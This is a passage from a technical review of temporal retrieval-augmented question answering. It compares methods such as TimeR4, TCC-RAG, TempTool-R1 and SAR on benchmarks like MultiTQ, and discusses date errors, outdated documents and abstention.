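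Correct answers can also be marked wrong because of ties or date formats. *TCC-RAG* describes a MultiTQ question whose reference answer is "Citizen (North Korea)", although South Korea and an American envoy were involved in matching events on the same day. A system that gave either of those answers would satisfy the time constraint but still be marked wrong.

A correct answer can be based on a wrong date, as was the case for more than a third of the correct answers in TDBench's tests. *TKG-Thinker*, which rewards exact matches in training, lists exact-match scoring among its limitations because such scoring doesn't assess the steps that led to an answer.

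Some newer evaluations assess temporal validity more directly. *TimelyRAG* (2026) uses GPT-5 to compare two systems' answers to the same question for both correctness and temporal validity. This is closer to what a user cares about, but the resulting counts of wins, ties and losses show only which system is better overall, not how often either one gives an outdated answer.

### Replications and newer models

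No independent team seems to have repeated TimeR4's main result from scratch. *TKG-Thinker* and Gong and colleagues list the same 72.8% for MultiTQ and the same breakdown as the original paper.

It is less clear whether *TCC-RAG* reran TimeR4 or copied its published scores. The paper reports running TimeR4's released model on MultiTQ, but all five scores match the published ones to the last digit. A saved model can give identical answers twice, but TimeR4's rewriting step uses GPT-3.5 over the internet, and its output tends to vary slightly. The paper also leaves TimeR4's Hits@10 column blank, though a new run should have made it possible to fill in.

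Copying scores from earlier papers has introduced at least one error. *MemoTime* lists TimeR4 as a fine-tuned system with 64.8% on TimeQuestions, but that is TimeR4's score with frozen ChatGPT. The fine-tuned version scored 78.1%. MemoTime scored 71.4% using GPT-4 Turbo without fine-tuning, so its claim to outperform the fine-tuned TimeR4 is wrong.

There also seems to be no published test of the complete pipeline with a leading model from 2026. The newest generator reported with it is DeepSeek V3.1, from 2025. Newer studies do test the general idea of ranking facts by date, and some are better controlled than the original experiments.

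*Time is Not a Label* (2026) adds a temporal reranker called ROMEM to an existing retrieval system, HippoRAG, and changes nothing else. ROMEM gradually turns a fact's vector away from the question's as the gap between their dates grows, and does so faster for relations that change often. The table shows results on part of MultiTQ for each of two models used to build the graph. MRR is higher when the right fact ranks nearer the top, and the last column is the share of questions answered correctly using the top five results.

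| Graph built with | System | MRR | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | HippoRAG | 0.203 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | HippoRAG with ROMEM | 0.337 | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | HippoRAG | 0.236 | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | HippoRAG with ROMEM | 0.316 | 31.2% |

Both versions rank the same candidates, so the improvement must come from the use of dates. The scores aren't comparable with TimeR4's, because the questions and the answer checking are different. The improvement also depends on a good reranker. When every relation used the same speed, MRR fell to 0.104, about half of what HippoRAG achieved without temporal reranking.

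Better ranking doesn't always produce better answers. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, ROMEM raised the share of relevant evidence found for temporal questions from 64.5% to 72.6%, but answer quality across the whole test stayed the same.

*TKG-Thinker* found an even larger effect on MultiTQ. Its agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, plans its own searches using date-aware tools. When these were replaced with a search by meaning alone, Hits@1 fell from 85.5% to 45.8%. The score hardly changed on single-step questions with "first" or "last" (92.0% to 90.9%), but it fell from 67.8% to 13.3% on After First questions. One would expect this pattern if the tools helped by handling dates, since only the After First questions have a cutoff date. But the agent had learned to search with the date-aware tools, and it would probably have adapted somewhat if retrained without them.

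The most cautious results come from *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar, 2026), which compares TempoRAG, a system that chooses a range of dates to suit each question, with a much cruder filter that always keeps evidence from within two years of the date. On 77 questions built from templates, TempoRAG got 94.8% right and the crude filter 93.5%, a difference of one question. On 193 questions about people and things that the researchers had held back during development, TempoRAG got 76.2% right and the crude filter 68.4%, a statistically significant difference. The difference on 500 questions from TimeQA was not statistically significant.

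Removing parts of the system showed that most of the gains came from keeping only evidence about the right entity and from using dates to help choose the best sentences. Having the system also check whether it had enough evidence, and search again if it didn't, took extra time and produced no additional correct answers.

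## Missing dates, wrong dates and outdated documents

Rewriting and reranking depend on stored dates, which are less reliable for documents than for the events in MultiTQ. If a system compares the question with the wrong date, it can discard the passage that contains the answer.

### Document date, event date and validity period

The document date is when someone wrote or published a text, and the event date is when the event it describes happened. The validity period is the time during which a stated fact holds. These can be years apart. *NuggetIndex* (2026) gives the example of a 2018 document that states a fact that remains true until 2022.

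Suppose a user asks who was Chancellor of Germany in 2015. The search finds a biography written in 2023, which says that Angela Merkel (born 1954) was chancellor from 2005 to 2021. The table shows what happens to this passage if a filter keeps only passages within two years of 2015.

| Date the filter uses | Value | Years from 2015 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document date | 2023 | 8 | Removed |
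| Event date (taking office) | 2005 | 10 | Removed |
| First date in the text (birth) | 1954 | 61 | Removed |
| Validity period | 2005–2021 | 0 | Kept |

A 2015 news article about former chancellor Gerhard Schröder would pass a filter on document date. The generator could then receive his name without Merkel's.

Piryani and colleagues list missing or unreliable timestamps among the causes of failed searches, along with mismatches between document dates and event dates. According to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), legal databases commonly store one date per provision and treat it as both the date of registration and the date of legal effect. A law registered in October that takes effect in January would then seem to apply in November.

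The usual remedy is to store periods and check whether they overlap. *Time and Space* (2026), which describes a memory system for personal AI agents, uses a simple test. If a fact holds from *s* to *e* and the question covers *s*_q to *e*_q, the fact is relevant when

*s* < *e*_q and *s*_q < *e*

Merkel's term as chancellor counts as valid for 2015. If the end of a period is unknown, the system leaves it open to avoid wrongly treating the fact as expired. But this means a 2018 article calling Merkel the chancellor could still count as valid for 2026. The system also stores the date it received each record, but uses this only to break ties, because a record that arrived later isn't more likely to be true.

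*TimelyRAG*, by contrast, keeps a document with no usable event date among the candidates by substituting the date on which the document became available. The system measures the distance from the question's date to the nearer end of a document's validity period, or counts it as zero if the date falls within that period. Without its validity period, however, the Merkel biography would count as eight years away from 2015.

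### Placeholder dates in a TimeQA index

Wrong dates can be very common. Agarwal and colleagues built an index for TempoRAG by cutting TimeQA's Wikipedia pages into 5,931 chunks. A program labelled each chunk with the first date in its text, or with 1 January 1970 if it found none. They found that this gave 662 chunks (11.2%) the 1970 placeholder and another 658 (11.1%) the subject's birth year.

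For at least 22% of the chunks, the stored date was usually unrelated to when their facts were true. The true share is probably higher, because the first date in a chunk can be irrelevant even if it isn't a birth year. The researchers' program caused these errors, not TimeQA.

A false date can do more harm than a missing one, because a program can recognize a missing date and handle it separately. The study's crude two-year filter would discard all 662 undated chunks for a question about 2005 but keep them all for a question about 1971.

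On 500 TimeQA questions, the top five results contained on average 46.8% of the relevant chunks with no date filter, 39.2% with the crude filter and 48.8% with TempoRAG. TempoRAG also uses the dates in the text, so it could keep the Merkel passage even with a stored date of 1954. It ignores any range longer than 45 years so that a lifespan isn't treated as a term of office, but this would also exclude Elizabeth II's reign (1952–2022).

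The crude filter didn't make the answers worse. The system selected a sentence containing the answer for 135 questions with the filter and 130 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

### TempoRAG's router

TempoRAG first uses DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify each question as current, historical or timeless. For current questions, the system takes the passages that best match the question's words and puts the newest first. For historical questions, it looks for passages dated within a certain range of the question's date. If the question gives only a year, the range starts at one year either side and widens to 1.75, 2.9 and finally 4 years, stopping once at least one passage falls inside.

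The router also decides whether to search. In practice, it skips the search only if the question also matches a short list of trivia cues, such as "2 + 2" or "H2O". It skipped the search for 10 of the 77 template questions and none of the other 693.

Agarwal and colleagues tried to replace the list with a router trained to decide when to search. Their first version skipped the search for 26 of the 77 questions, and accuracy fell from 94.8% to 74.0%. The second, trained on labels from Qwen2.5-7B, did much better but classified a question about who ran Twitter in 2022 as current. This error came partly from the labels. Among training questions that named a year from 2015 to 2021, Qwen had labelled between 17% and 63% as current, depending on the year. The researchers then added a rule that questions about 2024 or earlier are historical. The final router did exactly as well as the original list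 on all 770 questions.

The main limitation of these tests is that TempoRAG has no language model to write the answer, only an extractive reader that copies a name or sentence from the retrieved text. The reader can't answer from memory, so the tests can't show when skipping the search would be better, or how passages from the wrong time would affect a language model's answers. The reader is also weak. On TimeQA, none of the systems gave the exact reference answer to more than 5 of the 500 questions, so the researchers also counted sentences that contained it.

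The other test data are not fully independent of the system's development. The 193 "held-out" questions concern six subjects, such as the chief executive of Apple, that also appear in the original router's training data. The researchers also wrote some of the system's rules after looking at its failures on TimeQA.

### Outdated passages in the prompt

Even when dates are correct, a search may return outdated passages, and rerankers often place them above current ones. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how such passages affect the answers.

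The researchers compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and used a program to find sentences that had changed. A small language model then separated changes of fact from changes of wording with 96.8% accuracy. For each change of fact, a larger model wrote a question with a current answer and an outdated answer. This produced 96,124 questions, of which the researchers used 10,000 for testing.

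The prompt included today's date, the date of each document and an instruction to prefer the most recent information. Another language model graded each response as correct, wrong or missing, where "missing" means that the answering model expressed uncertainty. In the table, every prompt contains the passage with the current answer and two other passages, either both irrelevant or one irrelevant and one outdated.

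| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

Replacing one irrelevant passage with an outdated one raised the rate of wrong answers by 10 to 16 percentage points, even though the correct passage was still in the prompt. Most of the added errors are probably temporal hallucinations, since the rest of the prompt was unchanged. Irrelevant passages did little harm by comparison. Even with six of them in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B answered wrongly only 4.6% of the time.

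The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but the best order depended on the model. With only the current and outdated passages in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.1% of questions correctly when the newer one came first and 75.1% when it came last. Qwen did better with the newer passage last (70.0%) than first (42.1%). Sorting by date helped the fine-tuned generator in *Plan of Knowledge*, but with a different model, both orders need testing.

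Lowering the search scores of older documents only partly fixed the problem. The share of questions with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88.4% to 49.5%, but the share with a current one also fell, from 87.1% to 70.2%. Presumably, newer but less relevant documents replaced the current ones.

HoH may overstate the problem for ordinary web searches. Its outdated passages come from earlier versions of the same article, so they are nearly identical to the current ones, whereas outdated pages on the web vary much more. The models it tested are also from 2024.

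Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) ran a harsher test in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance, law, software or platform policy had changed. They then gave models a single outdated document, with no current one to compare it with, and looked only at questions the model had answered correctly without documents. GPT-5.5, a newer model, no longer gave the correct answer to 74 of its 83 medical questions.

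Such results depend heavily on the instructions. On medical questions with a neutral prompt, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B abandoned 30% and 37% of their correct answers. With an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, these rates rose to 66% and 75%. Prompts for retrieval systems often include such an instruction to stop the model from answering from memory, but it also makes outdated documents more likely to displace correct answers.

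In another experiment, the researchers kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model had to answer. The correct answer was the old one for the earlier date and the new one for the later date. When the prompt gave only the dates, Qwen 2.5 72B switched answers correctly in 6 of 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, each did so in at least 47.

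This is only partly a failure of reasoning, because a document's date and today's date aren't enough to tell whether anyone has replaced the guidance since. That is a good reason to store validity periods.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried reranking by date on sets of one current and two outdated documents. With accurate dates, the share of correct answers that the models abandoned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move outdated documents up the ranking.

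### When retrieval lowers the score

Retrieval can produce worse answers than no retrieval. *TEMPO* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,730 long questions collected from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Many of the questions, such as how a feature of Bitcoin has changed since 2017, need evidence from more than one period. Llama 3 70B wrote the answers, and GPT-4o scored them from 0 to 100 against a reference answer.

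| Documents given to Llama 3 70B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 77.3 |
| Ideal evidence, chosen in advance | 80.5 |
| Retrieved by DiVeR | 75.6 |
| Retrieved by BGE | 74.8 |
| Retrieved by BM25 (keyword search) | 73.8 |

All three retrievers in this test lowered the score, but the better ones lowered it less. Abdallah and colleagues hypothesize that documents covering only part of the required time mislead the generator, but they didn't test this. They also mention that the generator may be bad at combining evidence and that the grader may miss details in long answers.

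Ordinary irrelevance is another possibility. Even for DiVeR, the best retriever, a language model judged only 41% of the top ten documents relevant to the question's time. The rest could have come from the wrong period or been useless for other reasons. HoH gives the hypothesis some support, because irrelevant passages hardly affected a similar Llama model but outdated ones did. But HoH's questions are much simpler, and an incomplete document isn't the same as an outdated one. A better test would give the generator documents from only one of the required periods and compare the results with those for irrelevant documents of the same length.

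The differences are also small. Ideal evidence added 3.2 points, so retrieval could help only a little on questions that Llama could mostly answer from memory. The average seems to give each subject equal weight, so 10 questions about the cryptocurrency IOTA would count as much as 801 about history.

*AusClinBench* (2026), a test on current Australian clinical policy, provides contrary evidence. In July 2026, live web search raised the accuracy of all ten models tested to between 84% and 95%. They improved even on questions where the easiest answer to find online was outdated or from another country. Without search or the text of the policy, the models gave 571 wrong answers, and the researchers could identify the type of error in 153. Two thirds of these gave old Australian rules, 22% gave foreign rules, and 12% gave invented ones.

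The most likely reason for the difference is that these models lacked information they needed. They were also newer than Llama 3, and live search can usually reach the current version of a policy. TEMPO therefore shows that poor retrieval can be harmful, but it isn't a reason to avoid retrieval for facts that change.

### Skipping the search or declining to answer

When the evidence is weak, a system can answer from the model's memory or decline to answer. Memory is fine for arithmetic and other timeless questions but risky for anything that may have changed since the model's training. TEMPO's averages don't show which questions the system would have answered better without a search, so they offer little help in choosing between the two.

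To decline at the right time, a system has to detect when none of the passages fits. *TASTE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a selector that picks passages one at a time from a set of 20 and can stop before picking any. The selector records whether each passage's dates overlap with the question's, conflict with them or are missing. An undated passage therefore doesn't count as a conflict, whereas it would if its missing date were replaced with a 1970 placeholder.

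One test question asks for the nationality of Alexander Imich on 22 June 1922. A passage describes Imich as Polish-American and gives a birth year of 1903, but doesn't establish Imich's nationality in 1922. The selector correctly returned nothing.

The selector returned nothing for 80.9% of 665 unanswerable questions based on TimeQA, and wrongly did so for 2.4% of answerable ones across two test sets. Ordinary rerankers with a minimum score reached 70.4% at best, though the paper doesn't compare them at the same rate of wrong refusals. A simpler version of the selector, which ranked passages but hadn't learned when to stop, is a fairer comparison. It reached 73.3% with its minimum score set to give the same rate of wrong refusals. When the researchers removed all the date information and retrained the selector, its figure fell to 0.8%.

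These results may be optimistic. A language model extracted the dates from the passages, and those dates helped determine which passages counted as correct, so some extraction errors would go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether a generator gives better answers with the selected passages, or whether it declines to answer when it receives none.

Another approach is to train the generator to decline to answer. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this is needed. When asked who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, but Karina had divorced Jean-Luc Godard in 1965 and didn't marry Fabre until 1968.

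The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. It gave more exact answers than GPT-4o on both the easy and hard parts of TimeQA, and it recognized unanswerable questions 20% more often than a version trained only on worked examples. But training on worked examples made models overconfident, and reinforcement learning carried a similar risk.

The reward may be part of the reason. A perfect answer earned 2 points and a correct "No Answer" earned 1, while a completely wrong answer and an unnecessary refusal both earned 0. Suppose the model has one candidate answer, which is right with probability *p*, and otherwise the question has no answer. Answering earns 2*p* points on average and declining earns 1 − *p*, so answering scores higher on average whenever *p* is above one third. The reward therefore encourages some answers that are more likely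 to be wrong than right. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer, as HoH's scoring does, would raise the threshold to one half.

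## Methods that replace rewriting and reranking

TimeR4 relies on a language model to add the right date to the question and on a similarity search to shortlist the right facts. Newer systems try to do without one or both. Some split the question into smaller ones, others look up events in lists sorted by date, and several let a language model call search tools that filter by date.

### Splitting the question

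RTQA, a 2025 system, divides a question into parts and can divide those parts again. It solves the smallest parts first and uses their answers to solve the larger ones. It also answers the larger question directly as a backup. For the Iraq question, it would find the date of the ministry's visit, then the visitors after that date, then the earliest of them. RTQA scored 76.5% on MultiTQ overall and 42.4% on the multi-step questions in MultiTQ, compared with 72.8% and 33.5% for TimeR4.

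PoK, which Qian and colleagues built as a successor to TimeR4, has GPT-4o write the whole plan at the start. The plan may use only three operations: retrieve, rank and reason. Following the example in the prompt, a plan for the Iraq question would look like this:

1. Retrieve: When did the Danish Ministry visit Iraq?
2. Retrieve: Who visited Iraq after [answer 1]?
3. Rank: Sort these facts by time.
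4. Reason: Who is the first among [answer 2]?

Once the system fills in the date, the second line is almost the same as TimeR4's rewritten question. The main difference is that PoK searches for the date with a separate question, whereas TimeR4 takes it from the results of searching for the whole question. PoK also keeps TimeR4's reranking formula, so it is closer to a longer version of TimeR4's pipeline than to a replacement.

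The plan can handle longer questions. One of the paper's examples asks who held a position in the 4th United States Congress and was Secretary of State during Andrew Jackson's presidency. PoK finds the dates of the presidency, then the four secretaries of state, and narrows them down to Martin Van Buren, Edward Livingston and Louis McLane. This matches the reference answer, but both are wrong. That Congress sat from 1795 to 1797, when Van Buren and McLane were children, so only Livingston could have been a member.

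PoK's 83.2% on TimeQuestions almost certainly depends on fine-tuning on that dataset. Qian and colleagues don't say so outright, but they list the TimeQuestions training questions and say they used only a fifth of those in MultiTQ because that dataset is large. They also fine-tuned the encoder. PoK scored 61.3% on TimeQuestions with a frozen Llama 2 as the generator and 67.1% with a frozen GPT-4o.

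PoK calls a commercial model once per question, compared with about four times for RTQA. Qian and colleagues measured 2.28 seconds per question for PoK and 3.58 for RTQA, although PoK's time oddly includes 0.65 seconds for training. *TCC-RAG* timed RTQA at 1.82 seconds, so these times are comparable only within the same paper.

### Looking up events in sorted lists

A program that has all the visits to Iraq in date order can find the first one after 5 January without a similarity search. TCC-RAG, published in October 2026, builds such lists in advance. One set has a list for each relation and object, such as everyone who visited Iraq, and another has a list for each subject and relation, such as every country that China visited. A third structure stores direct links between two entities, for questions like when China negotiated with Iraq.

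The system answers the Iraq question in these steps:

1. A name-recognition program and a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, each pick out the names in the question. If their results differ, the language model chooses between them.
2. Fixed rules find the words "after" and "first". The language model identifies the relation and works out that Iraq is the place visited and that the question asks for the visitor.
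3. The system looks up the ministry's own visit to Iraq and gets the date, 5 January.
4. It opens the list of visits to Iraq, finds the place where 5 January falls, and takes the first later event, which is Straw's visit.
5. A generator writes the answer.

The fourth step uses binary search, which checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the date, and repeats. A list of 1,000 visits takes about ten checks. (TCC-RAG dates Straw's visit to 2006, which falls within the period that the event data covers. The year 2016 in the TimeR4 paper is probably a mistake.)

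This avoids several of TimeR4's problems. The program compares dates exactly, and the right visit can't drop off a short list for being worded less like the question. The lists also separate people who praised Juan Carlos from people he praised, if the language model assigns the roles correctly.

The table shows Hits@1 on MultiTQ with three frozen generators:

| Generator | All | Single-step | Multi-step |
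|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 83.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.7% | 87.9% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.7% | 91.1% | 69.1% |

Even with the smallest model, TCC-RAG did much better on multi-step questions than RTQA or the fine-tuned PoK.

The lists seem to be responsible for most of this. When the researchers replaced them with an ordinary search by meaning, the multi-step score with DeepSeek fell from 69.1% to 12.7%, while the single-step score fell only to 83.7%. But this comparison doesn't show how much better the lists are than rewriting and reranking. TimeR4, which also searches by meaning but adds rewriting, reranking and a fine-tuned generator, reached 33.5% on the multi-step questions.

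Reading the question in stages also helped, as the overall score fell to 77.8% when a single prompt extracted everything at once. A final filter, which removes duplicates and any remaining facts from the wrong time, added only 0.6 points overall and 2.7 on multi-step questions. It probably had little left to remove because the lookup had already applied the time constraint.

The lookup found at least one fact for 84.5% of the MultiTQ questions, and the system answered 91.2% of those correctly. For the rest, it fell back on a search by meaning and answered 49.2% correctly. These fallback questions account for slightly more than half of the errors (about 4,300 of 8,400).

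The other errors may be harder to fix, because the lookup returned something and nothing triggered another attempt. *SAR* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can happen. When asked who won the 2014 Grammy for Album of the Year, a search by meaning finds Taylor Swift, whom the graph lists with the relation "win a nomination for", but the winner was Daft Punk. If TCC-RAG matched "won" to the nomination relation, it would open a list of nominees, find one from 2014 and never use the fallback.

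TCC-RAG's lookup also requires the anchor event and the answer to have the same relation, as when both are visits, so it can't handle questions like who was president when John Lennon was shot.

The lists are also less useful in a sparse graph, where many contain only one event and there is nothing to sort. Even so, TCC-RAG scored 71.0% on TimeQuestions, whose events are fairly sparse, compared with 65.5% for RTQA using the same frozen generator. On implicit questions, the scores were 69.4% and 60.1%. The paper doesn't report how often the system used its fallback on this dataset.

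TCC-RAG used an average of 605 input tokens (words or parts of words) per question on MultiTQ, compared with 1,404 for RTQA. It was slightly slower, at 2.11 seconds compared with RTQA's 1.82, mainly because it extracts the names twice. It makes at least three language-model calls per question. The lists take little space because each event appears once in each of the three structures.

### Letting a model call search tools

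*TempTool-R1* (Huang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model three tools for searching the graph. One returns the date of a given event. The other two find the missing subject or object of an event and accept a time limit such as "after 5 January".

On the Iraq question, the model first searches for the date the ministry visited Iraq, then for who visited after that date. The tool returns Straw on 6 January and Obama on 9 January, and the model picks Straw. The model writes the queries and identifies the earliest result, while ordinary code applies the date limit.

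Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to use these tools. They first trained it on 24,000 examples that DeepSeek-V3.2 had generated, including 10,000 from MultiTQ. They then used reinforcement learning on 6,000 questions, most of which the model had previously answered incorrectly. The reward gave no credit for the choice of tools if the model looked up the visitors before the anchor date. Dates had to match exactly to earn credit, while names and relations could earn partial credit.

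| Model using the tools | Single-step | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 75.5% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on examples | 91.2% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on examples, then reinforcement learning | 95.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, untrained | 91.4% | 73.0% |

The last row is the most useful for anyone building a system. GPT-4o mini came within about two points of the fully trained model on multi-step questions without any training for the task. This more capable model needed little more than the tools, while the small model also needed the training.

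The trained model scored 85.1% overall on MultiTQ, almost exactly the average of its single-step and multi-step scores. MultiTQ has many more single-step questions, so with its actual mix the score would be about 89.5%. Huang and colleagues apparently tested on a more even mix or averaged the two groups' scores, so the multi-step scores are a better basis for comparison with other systems. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the answers, and it accepts "October 2010" where the reference is "2010-10". Its verdicts agreed with human ones 92% of the time, so a difference of a point or two between this system and another is very weak evidence that either is better.

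TempTool-R1 took about 1.5 seconds per question on average, slightly less than the untrained model. Its tools use two other 8-billion-parameter models to match names and relations to the graph, so describing it as a 4-billion-parameter system is misleading.

Some of the training carried over to unfamiliar data. A version trained only on other datasets scored 78.5% on MultiTQ, compared with 85.1% for the full version. The model still usually chose the right tools, and most of the drop came from extracting unfamiliar names and relations incompletely.

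Hu and colleagues' system, SAR, needs no training. Its language model writes a search with a time limit, and a program discards every fact outside that limit before ranking the rest. Filtering before ranking would keep TimeR4 from losing the right fact in its second search. SAR also compares the subject, relation and object separately, which makes it easier to distinguish a winner from a nominee. When Hu and colleagues removed this step, the multi-step score fell from 50.0% to 37.9%.

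With GPT-4.1, SAR scored 78.2% overall on a sample of 560 MultiTQ questions, with 90.0% on single-step questions and 50.0% on multi-step ones. Hu and colleagues describe the sample as evenly divided between the two types, but an even split would give an overall score of 70%. Judging from the reported scores, about 165 of the questions were probably multi-step, so the 50.0% has a margin of error of roughly 8 points. Hu and colleagues report no token counts or running times. In the printed algorithm, a question that needs two searches takes at least six model calls.

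*MemoTime* combines tools with decomposition. Its language model builds a tree of smaller questions and chooses one or more search tools for each. The system also stores successful solutions and shows them to the model when a similar question comes up. Using GPT-4 Turbo, it scored 77.9% on MultiTQ and 53.8% on the multi-step questions. (A second table in the paper gives 76.3% overall.)

With GPT-4o mini, removing the stored solutions lowered MemoTime's multi-step score from 40.3% to 26.1%, and removing the tree lowered it to 19.3%. MultiTQ favors this kind of memory because its questions come from templates, so a solution to one question often fits many others. MemoTime prompts a language model to classify the question, divide it, choose tools, select facts and check the results, so it probably uses more computation per question than TCC-RAG, except when it can reuse a stored solution.

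Gong and colleagues trained their agent, Temp-R1, on hard questions first. It scored only 55.0% on multi-step questions, although it has twice as many parameters as the model in TempTool-R1. So reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a good result, and the choice of tools and training examples may matter more than model size.

Another agent's results varied widely between test sets. Wen, Xue and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced Multi-hop Reasoning for Temporal Knowledge Question Answering* (2026), trained a model to move through the graph from one entity to the next. At each step, the model reads some facts about the current entity and either chooses another entity or answers. It scored 98.2% on CronQuestions but 59.4% on TimeQuestions, slightly below the 60.5% that TwiRGCN scored in 2022 without a large language model. Wen and colleagues didn't test it on MultiTQ.

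### Comparisons that share a language model

The best published scores on MultiTQ come from systems that use very different language models:

| System | Language model | Trained for the task | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoK | Llama 2 7B (GPT-4o for plans) | Yes | 40.9% |
| RTQA | DeepSeek or GPT-4o mini | No | 42.4% |
| SAR | GPT-4.1 | No | 50.0% |
| MemoTime | GPT-4 Turbo | No | 53.8% |
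| Temp-R1 | 8-billion-parameter model | Yes | 55.0% |
| TCC-RAG | DeepSeek V3.1 | No | 69.1% |
| TempTool-R1 | Qwen3-4B | Yes | 75.3% |

Later papers disagree about which model RTQA used. *TCC-RAG* lists it as DeepSeek, while Huang and colleagues say it was GPT-4o mini, which their own untrained system also used. The main conclusion holds either way, because TCC-RAG beat RTQA's multi-step score by 27 points with DeepSeek and by 22 with GPT-4o mini.

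TCC-RAG's claimed 63% relative improvement on multi-step questions depends on which earlier systems are counted. Its comparison omits ProgTQA, a 2024 system that turns each question into a formal query. Huang and colleagues list ProgTQA at 75.0% on multi-step questions, higher than TCC-RAG's 69.1% and almost equal to TempTool-R1's score. ProgTQA compared less well on single-step questions (81.7%), which Huang and colleagues attribute to its need for correct query syntax.

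Three of the newer systems have results with GPT-4o mini, without any training for the task:

| System with GPT-4o mini | Single-step | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|
| Tools from TempTool-R1 | 91.4% | 73.0% |
| TCC-RAG | 87.9% | 64.6% |
| MemoTime | 73.0% | 40.3% |

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because TCC-RAG uses Llama 3.1 8B to read the question, TempTool-R1's tools use their own matching models, and the papers score answers differently. These differences could partly explain the 8-point gap between the two methods, but they are less likely to explain MemoTime's much lower score. MemoTime also filters strictly by date, so its score may be lower because it makes more decisions by prompting a model, and each decision could be wrong.

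SAR's tests give a better-controlled comparison, because Hu and colleagues ran several systems on the same questions with the same models. With GPT-4.1, SAR answered 50.0% of the multi-step questions correctly, compared with 28.6% for TempAgent, an earlier agent that also filters by date. With GPT-3.5, SAR answered 18.0% correctly and TempAgent 16.8%. SAR's method therefore helped little on multi-step questions unless the model was capable enough to use it.

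TCC-RAG, RTQA and the re-run of TimeR4 used the same frozen model, DeepSeek V3.1, on TimeQuestions, and TCC-RAG scored highest at 71.0%. The MemoTime paper gives two scores for MemoTime with GPT-4 Turbo, 71.4% in one table and 68.1% in another. The lower score fits the paper's breakdown by question type and would put MemoTime below TCC-RAG.

### What happens to a wrong anchor date

All of these systems must still find the date of the ministry's visit before they can find the next visitor. They differ in how they handle a failed search for that date and in whether a wrong date could be detected.

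| System | If the search finds no anchor event | If it finds the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| TimeR4 | May take a date from the model's memory | Uses the wrong date |
| PoK | Still receives the most similar facts | Uses the wrong date |
| RTQA | Can use the direct answer instead | Can use the direct answer instead |
| TCC-RAG | Switches to a search by meaning | Uses the wrong date |
| TempTool-R1 | Tells the model that there are no results | Usually uses the wrong date |
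| SAR | Still receives the most similar facts | May reject the final answer and try again |
| MemoTime | Can search again, reword or divide the question | May reject the evidence and try again |

One clear advantage of TCC-RAG and TempTool-R1 over TimeR4 is that a failed lookup is visible. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the tool failed to match "ask for" in the question to "consult" in the graph and returned "No results found". The model couldn't answer, but the message indicated a problem, which a similarity search wouldn't have done.

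A wrong date that looks plausible is harder to catch. If the search for the ministry's visit returned Bayh's visit instead, TCC-RAG would wrongly pick the ministry, just as TimeR4 would. Its final filter would miss the error because it checks facts against the same wrong date. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that wrong tool results can carry through to later steps.

RTQA's backup answer offers some protection because it doesn't depend on the smaller questions. But it helps only if the direct search succeeds and the model then chooses the right answer, and direct search is weakest on questions that need several steps.

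SAR and MemoTime instead have a language model check the work. In SAR's worked example, the question asks who visited the Turkish president Abdullah Gül in the same month as China. The first attempt stops at the date of China's visit and gives that as the answer. The checker rejects it because the question asks for a person, and the second attempt finds Dragan Šutanovac.

This error is easy to detect. If SAR had instead found the wrong month and named someone who visited then, the answer would have been a person and would have looked supported by the retrieved facts. Removing the checker lowered SAR's score by only 1.2 points, or about seven questions out of 560. MemoTime checks each smaller question as well as the whole question, so it has more chances to catch a wrong date. But if a wrong date passes the check, the system may store the faulty solution and reuse it.

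Repeated anchor events also remain a problem. Hu and colleagues mention visits by China to Gül in both 2009 and 2012 when explaining the search, but the agent in their example uses only the 2009 visit. TCC-RAG likewise describes taking the date from a single anchor event. SCoP keeps every possible date, which would be easy to add to any system that filters with ordinary code.
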